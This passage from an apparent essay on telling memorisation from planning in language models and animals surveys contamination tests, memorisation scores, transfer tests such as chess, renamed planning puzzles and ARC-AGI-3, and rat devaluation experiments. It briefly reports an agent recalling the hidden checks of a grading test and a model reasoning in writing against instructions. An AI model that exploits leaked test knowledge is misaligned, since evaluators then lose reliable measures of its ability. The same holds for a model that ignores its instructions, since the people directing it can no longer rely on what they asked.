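Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each MMLU question. Five of the six models they tested restored its exact wording in 13% to 21% of cases, which is hard to do by luck. They also blanked out a word in the question, and the same five models restored it at least half the time. But models can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the overall estimate that they had memorised 72.5% of the questions is probably much too high. The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never restored anything exactly, but it also did little better than chance on ordinary questions, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The hidden-option test is not entirely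 reliable either, since *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models guessed a few hidden options even in newly written problems.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often the completion test gives a false alarm. Anand tested seven models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, including the 2026 contest, which took place after all seven models were released. Given the first 80% of a 2026 problem, the models produced an exact completion 6.2% of the time. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to guess. Given 60% of the problem or less, the models produced no exact completions. Anand recommends showing at most 60%, leaving at least 15 words to restore, and comparing the result with other developers' models on the same items.

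The test can also miss contamination. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by further training versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Both showed almost no recall, although one came from the model that had completed more than half of MATH-500 for Wu and colleagues. The further training may have removed the exact wording but left some of the benefit of having seen the problems.

If a model writes out a test item without being shown any of it, that is much stronger evidence that it saw the item in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered one test question and then kept writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test. Over many runs, it wrote out 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

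Giving no credit for these items cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. The lower figure may understate ERNIE's ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The method also detects only the leaked items that a model writes out, so finding none doesn't show that the training data contained none.

A related method, membership inference, checks whether a model finds a passage suspiciously easy to predict. Morris and colleagues found that it works when the training set is small for the size of the model. They calculate that current language models train on far too much text for it to work on an average passage.

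### Using tests written after training

A model's training data cannot include a test written after its training cutoff, the date when those data end. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs that problems from the 2024 AIME were in the training data of most leading models.

This check needs a reliable cutoff date and a steady supply of new problems, because each test stays fresh only for a while. GPT-5 has the best average in their results, 91.3% over four contests, but OpenAI released it months after those contests. New contest problems may also resemble older ones. Anand notes that the MathArena team found similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems that had been online before the contest.

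A computer can generate problems that are almost certain to be new, such as the random sums Wu and colleagues used, but solving them still requires the same arithmetic as any other sum.

### Measuring what one example contributes

All these checks ask whether a system has seen an item. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much seeing it mattered. Their memorisation score for a training example is

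memorisation score = P(correct | example in training) − P(correct | example left out)

where each P is the chance that a newly trained network gives the example its correct label. Suppose that networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it 20% of the time. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so most of the success depends on having seen that photograph. For a more typical photograph, the two figures might be 0.97 and 0.96. The networks are nearly always right, but the score is only 0.01, because the other examples taught them enough.

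A low score can mislead if the training data contain duplicates. If a photograph appears twice, leaving out one copy changes little, so both copies can score near zero even if the network has stored the label.

Measuring the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated it by training 2,000 to 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks trained on each example with those that were not. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of examples scored 0.3 or more.

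Removing these memorised examples lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of examples at random. The memorised examples were often unusual, and they helped the network label similar unusual photographs in the test. Memorisation can therefore help a network generalise, so success on a new case does not rule out memorisation.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) applied the same subtraction to language models. Each of 2,048 invented programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. The models were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on tasks whose facts they hadn't been trained on. They scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher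 when they had been trained on the fact, a modest gain given that the training data repeated each record 32 times.

Some of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks or changed the structure of the data or code around them, whereas rewording had eliminated the gain in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. The likely reason is that Singh's models had learned to link an answer to the task's identifier, so they could still recall the answer when the rest of the wording changed.

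### Tracing an answer to its sources

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical. The influence function, a method that needs less computation, estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used it on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions.

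| Questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or code for it in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps of many of the arithmetic questions, but they had little influence.

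The 5 million documents were a small part of the training data, so the models may have relied on rarer documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the consistent results for the slope questions support that view. Their evidence counts against a stored answer but does not show planning, because a model that puts two points into (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) is following a stored procedure, which belongs in the middle of the memoriser–planner range.

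### How much a language model can store

If a model had too little room for the answers, there would be no need to search for them. Morris and colleagues measured the room by training models on random strings. Since no rule predicts a random string, whatever a model can predict about it must be stored. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For N strings,

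stored bits = 704N − bits still needed to specify the strings, given the model

As N grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits, which was based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of small models.

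The difference determines whether GPT-2 small can store the 23-megabyte table of all six-wall mazes. Its capacity is about 56 megabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, which is enough, but only about 12 megabytes at 0.8 bits per parameter, which is too small.

The limit means that a large language model cannot memorise all of its training text, but it could still memorise a particular test. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that amount. The 5,000 mathematics problems that Schaeffer and colleagues used would take up only a few megabytes.

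Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so in that setting completing a passage was a sign of generalisation.

### What counts as unseen

The main difficulty is defining "unseen". Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by as much on the other half. Training on texts that merely resembled the problems made almost no difference. The other half was literally unseen, but the model had learned something that the two halves shared.

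It is less clear whether the model had learned to reason better in general. Its score on another set of detective puzzles did not change, but that score was close to chance from the start. Training on reworded copies of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so the benefit sometimes extends to a different benchmark.

In the dialogue between Gillen and MacDermott, Gillen says that any measure of the distance between a new task and the training data has to reflect the learner's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of pattern it picks up most readily. Nobody has such a measure for large models, so Gillen relies on an intuitive sense of what is different. Gillen suspects that this is close enough, but MacDermott is not sure.

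The maze shows how far intuition can go wrong. Rotated by 90 degrees, it looks new, but the symmetry table still covers it. With the left and right buttons swapped, it looks exactly the same, and that table fails. An investigator who calls a task new should therefore say which stored pattern would fail on it. (Changing the task on purpose, the subject of the next section, is a way to test this.)

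Even clear proof of memorisation may apply to only part of a behaviour. The map search relies on a stored record of the walls, but it is still planning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an AI agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that had to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the agent to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, although the task never mentioned them. This is strong evidence that the agent had stored the ranges, but it doesn't show how the agent would find notes that fit them.

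## Testing the behaviour on unfamiliar versions of the task

A transfer test keeps the structure of a task but changes its familiar surface details or setting. A system that has stored the answers to the familiar version should do worse on the changed one, while one that works the answers out should do about as well on both. But scores can also fall or hold up for reasons unrelated to memorisation or planning, so how much we can conclude from them depends on the design of the test.

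### Designing a transfer test

The investigator first writes down what stays the same and what changes. Suppose a robot solves the five-by-five maze, and it might be using the move table, the symmetry table for all three-wall mazes, or the map search. The test can keep the buttons and the size of the grid, always tell the robot where the walls and the goal are, and change only the layout. The variants should run from near to far, with a prediction for each method:

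- **The original maze, turned by 90 degrees.** Only the move table fails.
- **A new arrangement of three walls.** The move table works only by luck. The symmetry table and the search still work.
- **Six walls.** The symmetry table has no entries for such mazes, so only the search works.

A robot that solves new three-wall mazes but fails on mazes with six walls is probably using something like the symmetry table. If the investigator had tried only the rotated maze, the robot would have appeared to be planning.

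Researchers should make their predictions before running the test, because almost any score is easy to explain afterwards. For example, a fall from 95% to 70% could be explained as a planner having some trouble or as a memoriser drawing on many stored patterns.

The variants should also be equally difficult. Extra walls often make the route longer, so a fair test would use only six-wall mazes that take six moves, like the original. Where such matching is impossible, the investigator can vary difficulty separately from familiarity. Here are invented scores for three systems:

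| System | Familiar, easy | Familiar, hard | Unfamiliar, easy | Unfamiliar, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 93% | 58% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 63% | 58% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 93% | 58% |

All three systems fall from 95% on familiar easy problems to 58% on unfamiliar hard ones, so comparing only those two conditions would not tell them apart. System A loses 35 points when problems get harder and only 2 when they become unfamiliar, so difficulty explains nearly all of its fall. System B loses 5 points to difficulty and 32 to unfamiliarity, as we would expect from a memoriser. System C fails only when a problem is both hard and unfamiliar. It may work out easy answers and recall hard ones, or it may be a planner that uses so much effort on the unfamiliar form that it has too little left for a hard problem. These four scores are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

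### Chess positions that few people have seen

Chess is a convenient game for such a test, because databases of past games give a rough idea of which positions a language model is likely to have met in training. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions, 500 of each of three kinds:

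- Well-known positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Random-play positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them was in the database.
- Scrambled positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The measure was centipawn loss, the damage a move does in hundredths of a pawn, according to the chess engine Stockfish:

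loss = min(1,000, max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after it))

The engine's own choice has a loss of 0, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of legal moves in brackets.

| Model | Well-known | Random play | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (37%) | 893 (18%) | 989 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (86%) | 514 (72%) | 849 (32%) |
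| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (97%) | 441 (79%) | 838 (35%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (100%) | 70 (100%) | 287 (88%) |

Models from other companies followed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8.2% of random-play positions and 51.6% of scrambled ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17% and 72%. When the GPT models answered with little or no reasoning, even their legal moves in scrambled positions were no better than random legal moves.

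Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence. They accept that a good move may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same in every position, so a system that has learned them should not break them more often in unfamiliar ones. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which people had to spot a double check (an attack on the king by two pieces at once). When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, both experts and novices became slower but still made errors less than 1% of the time.

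However, the scrambled positions also made it harder to find a legal move. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the well-known positions, and a player in check may make only moves that end the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed an illegal move in 21.9% of the scrambled positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one, so its illegal moves in these positions came almost entirely from failing to deal with check. Checks do not explain all the illegal moves by other models, since GPT-4o's rate rose from 33% in random-play positions to 52% in scrambled ones even when there was no check.

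Claude also failed in some positions because it reasoned in writing, against instructions, and hit the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a move. This happened in 40% of the scrambled positions and in none of the well-known ones. Excluding these truncated answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in scrambled positions from 72% to 54%.

Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position. This suggests that the kinds differ in difficulty, though scrambled positions were probably unfamiliar to Leela too.

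Reasoning helped in every kind of position, but Pleiss and colleagues think it mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 reasoning tokens cut the loss by 22.5% in well-known positions and by only 3.8% in scrambled ones. Based on the figures in the table, the ratio of GPT-5's loss in scrambled positions to its loss in well-known ones also rose from about 15 to about 31.

This interpretation is not very convincing. The ratio grew because the loss in well-known positions fell nearly to zero, while the difference between the two kinds of position shrank from about 780 centipawns to 280. Reasoning brought the largest relative improvement, 85%, in random-play positions, which were not in the database. The per-token measure also penalises any position that takes longer to work out, and GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on scrambled positions as on well-known ones.

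The results are good evidence that these models rely heavily on familiar patterns when they answer at once, and some evidence that GPT-5 works out part of the answer when it can reason first. They don't cleanly separate memorisation from planning, because Pleiss and colleagues had no set of hard familiar positions or easy unfamiliar ones. They argue that familiar and unfamiliar positions can't be matched perfectly, since a position is unfamiliar because of its odd structure. As a partial remedy, they suggest rare positions that could occur in a real game and that match the familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. They also define memorisation as success on familiar positions, whatever the method, so even a pure search program would count as memorising when it played a standard opening.

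### Renaming the parts of a puzzle

Renaming the objects and actions in a puzzle changes how familiar it looks without changing the number of steps in the solution. Renaming them makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, renames the actions and conditions. Picking up a block becomes "Attack". It requires "Province" (the block is clear), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty), and it results in "Pain" (the hand is holding the block).

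*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 106 problems in Blocksworld but only 3 in the Mystery version, which changes the names, when both were written in a formal planning language. It concludes that the successes probably came from pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

Three years later, the drop is much smaller. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a planning competition. The new block problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in the commonly used PlanBench problems. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

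| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, won its track of the 2023 competition. It had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem but typically needed only seconds, so the comparison does not measure its large advantage in efficiency.

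Recognising the puzzles behind the random names probably doesn't explain Gemini's success. In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified the puzzle in four of the eight domains, for example recognising Sokoban from a grid with things to push, and never did so in the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

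The model could still be using a stored strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This works for any number of blocks, whatever names are used, and doesn't require comparing alternative plans. Like the compass rule in the maze, it is a stored rule, but it never gets stuck. A model that had learned such a rule could pass the renaming test in Blocksworld without much planning.

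Sokoban is harder to solve with a simple rule, because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This looks like limited but real planning. The other domains don't divide neatly, however. Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu at Floortile, another of the puzzles, and much worse at Rovers.

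Scores can also fall after renaming for reasons other than memorisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may be why it failed some of them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that a safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to a Mystery Blocksworld problem as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack".

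People also have trouble with disguised problems. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people several versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. The versions had the same underlying structure but different stories and rules, and some took people up to 16 times as long as others. A familiar description helps a planner keep track of the situation, so some loss of speed or accuracy on an unfamiliar version is normal and doesn't by itself show that the planner had memorised the easier one.

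### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi was also central to a dispute in 2025 about whether failures on puzzles reveal a lack of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size. Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

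The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less working once the puzzles became too hard, and giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle with three or more pairs. That is plausible, but River Crossing also offers more choices at each move, so the two puzzles differ in difficulty as well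 as familiarity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two main objections. The first was that the models had lost marks on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, since a boat for three people cannot get six or more pairs across. The second was that the models might run out of room to write the answer, or stop early to keep it short. At about ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models had.

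Lack of room in the answer does not explain the failures with eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the first error with eight disks usually came around the 40th move. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had trouble with about eight disks or more, so the length of a single answer was not the only problem.

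A model's accuracy can collapse even if it keeps following the right procedure, though. If a system knows the procedure but slips on 1% of its moves, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. This gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. Executing plans unreliably is a serious weakness, but a different one from having no plan. It would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words, so random sampling alone does not explain the errors, but a model can also make systematic slips while following the right procedure.

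Lawsen instead asked for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy in a small trial. Asking for a program removes the problem of length but makes the test much easier to pass by memorisation, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could recall it without being able to plan the moves.

A simple routine can also solve some large puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. This version can be solved by having one pair take another across, come back, and fetch the next, which takes 197 crossings and never leaves an actor without their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. So the number of moves is a poor guide to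 how much planning a puzzle requires.

More recent models can handle much longer solutions. When Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-5 a problem about controlling a lift, it wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

### Games without instructions

A harder transfer test gives the system a new game without explaining the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. To plan in such a game, a system must first build a world model from its own experience.

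The designers also tried to prevent one stored method from solving several games. They took it as a sign that two games were too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This is a practical way to decide what counts as unseen, although a neural network might still process two games similarly even if they need very different programs.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a typical successful human player:

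level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the human player took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a system that completed just the first level of every game at human speed would score 6.7%. In March 2026, the best models scored far less than that, between 0.1% and 0.5%.

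Such a low score does not show which ability is missing. A model might misread the grid, fail to discover the rules, or plan badly even with the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) partly separates these causes by using text games that a model can play with or without being given the rules. Its text imitations of five ARC-AGI-3 games did not reproduce people's advantage in the number of steps needed. This suggests that part of the original difficulty was visual or spatial, although the imitations could not copy the games' logic exactly.

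The harness, the software that controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use, mattered even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them. The table compares results with and without such changes. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

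| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special set-up. Comparing that score with the ones from March would therefore be misleading. On the standard set-up, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 70.3% in eight months.

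Whether an adapted set-up weakens the evidence for planning depends on what it adds. If a maze robot lost its map after every step, its failures would show little about how well it could search. Giving it a memory would fix this without telling it where the walls were. Astra's adapted set-up similarly preserves the model's own reasoning and adds no hints about the games. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore suggests that Astra could already plan well enough for these games, and that the standard set-up made it lose track of what it had learned.

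*ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness people had designed around particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the success on the first game may be due to the people who chose the strategy.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. That is a reasonable aim, but a test of whether a model can plan works better without obstacles unrelated to planning. The standard score is still the better guide to how the model will perform in a product that discards its reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both set-ups.

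The way Astra played is stronger evidence of planning than its score alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. It kept notes on where objects were, what each control did, and sequences of moves it had yet to make. In a separate trial where it could also write and run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game with guards, added rules for combat and the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Both the world model and the search are visible in this case, although Astra planned with its code rather than alone.

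Training on similar games could still account for some of the success. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of such puzzles, then train it on the solutions until little in the test is really new. As evidence, the paper cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had given it the numbering or told it which benchmark it was taking. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to train for them in this way.

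If Astra had practised on many similar games, it could have stored good habits for exploring games and common ideas about how they work, but not the layout and rules of a private game it had never seen. Those habits might include building a model of the game and searching it, in which case the training would have taught Astra to plan.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds symbolic world models, but says that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. The games are a limited test of its robustness, because their rules involve no chance and their goals are fixed. A less familiar test would be a game in which the same action sometimes has different effects, or the goal changes after the player has learned how to reach it.

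## Changing the goal, the route or the payoff

A revaluation test changes what an outcome is worth, or what leads to it, and checks whether behaviour adjusts before any retraining. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to press a lever that delivers charged batteries, and someone then fills the machine with dead ones. If the robot has stored the response "press the lever", it will keep pressing, because that response doesn't depend on what a battery is worth. If it predicts what a press will bring and compares this with its other options, it will stop as soon as it learns the batteries are dead.

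Transfer tests make a task look unfamiliar, which can hinder a planner too. In a revaluation test, everything can look exactly as it did in training, so unfamiliar surroundings are a less likely explanation for a failure. But the system must have information about the change, since a planner with outdated information goes wrong, like a desert ant that has been moved off course. The system must also be unable to learn from its actions during the test, because a model-free learner will also stop pressing a lever after receiving the devalued reward enough times. Researchers therefore usually test animals "in extinction", with the lever no longer delivering anything.

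### Tolman's rats

The psychologist Edward Tolman believed that rats learn the layout of a place, not only which turns lead to a reward. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day onward. Until then the third group made far more errors than the rats that always found food, but a day after first finding food they did about as well. They had evidently learned much of the maze before they found any food in it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it is hard to explain if rats learn only by repeating what has earned them food.

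*Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006) describes an earlier detour experiment in which rats learned three paths of different lengths to one goal box. When a block closed only the shortest path, they took the second shortest. The two shorter paths joined before the goal, and when the block was beyond that junction, the rats went directly to the third path. A rat with a fixed order of preference would have tried the second path both times. These rats seem to have worked out that the block cut off both shorter paths. They had walked all three paths before, though, so they did not have to find a new one.

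Tolman's best-known experiment required rats to choose a new path. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered new paths that fanned out in different directions. Of the 53 rats that chose one, 19 took the path that ended closest to where the food had been, and nine took the next most popular one.

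This result has rarely been replicated. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this kind, including the original, on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. Tolman and colleagues had left a lamp shining behind the place where the food had been, so some of their rats may have been approaching the light. Duvelle and Grieves found little sign of this in later experiments.

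Singer and colleagues had more success when they gave rats a simpler choice. The rats learned that food lay in the middle arm of a three-arm maze and in one of the side arms. The experimenters then closed the usual entrances to the side arms and opened two new passages to them from the end of the middle arm. When all the arms looked alike, the rats chose the correct passage 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the side arms had different linings, which the rats could not see from the point of choice, 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on the first test. So rats can sometimes use what they know of a maze to pick a new route, but the evidence is much weaker than the fame of Tolman's shortcut suggests.

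### When the food loses its worth

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats press a lever because of the food it brings. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing and received another type without pressing. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had earned and a control group an aversion to the other food. Researchers can create such an aversion by making rats ill after they eat the food. In a test without any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

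The control group matters because illness might make any rat less eager to press. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference in pressing must therefore come from what the rats had learned about which food the lever produced. This is planning in its simplest form, with one action and one predicted outcome.

Longer training changes the result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that moderately trained rats respond when the food loses its value, while extensively trained rats go on pressing. Pressing has become a habit, triggered by the lever and its surroundings whether or not the rat still wants the food. The rat has gone from planning to memorisation, although its behaviour during training looks the same.

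Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce the same change in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that it would deliver no more shocks. Longer training did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed, and the other four experiments also failed to produce stronger habits.

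Some people keep responding after a devaluation, but not necessarily out of habit. In several experiments, researchers devalued a snack by having people eat it until they were full, but someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) therefore used money, and devalued a response by making it lose money instead of earning it. Most of their 107 participants adjusted, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same relationship between apparent habits and less effective devaluation when they reanalysed two earlier experiments with food.

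People may still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act quickly, but the same people acted according to their goals when they had longer to prepare. But before concluding from a revaluation test that a response is habitual, an investigator needs to check that the outcome has lost its value for each individual.

### The two-step task

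A devaluation experiment gives only one good measurement per subject, because the food can lose its value only once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats the test on every trial. A person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time. For option B, the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers two more options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly over the session.

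Suppose a person chooses A, the rare transition takes them to the blue screen, and they win money there. Suppose also that they had valued everything at 0.5 and that a win moves an estimate 40% of the way toward 1. A model-free learner raises the value of A, the choice that came before the win, to 0.7. B stays at 0.5, so the learner will tend to choose A again.

A model-based learner credits the blue screen, whose value rises to 0.7 while red stays at 0.5. It then works out what each option is worth:

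A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

This learner will tend to switch to B because B is the better way to get back to blue. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each possible outcome of choosing A.

| What happened after A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
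| Common transition, no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

Seventeen people did about 200 trials each, and they behaved like a mixture of the two learners. A win made them more likely to repeat their choice, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined both methods, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though individuals differed a good deal. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, which the researchers had expected to follow the model-free values alone.

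### Storing where things lead

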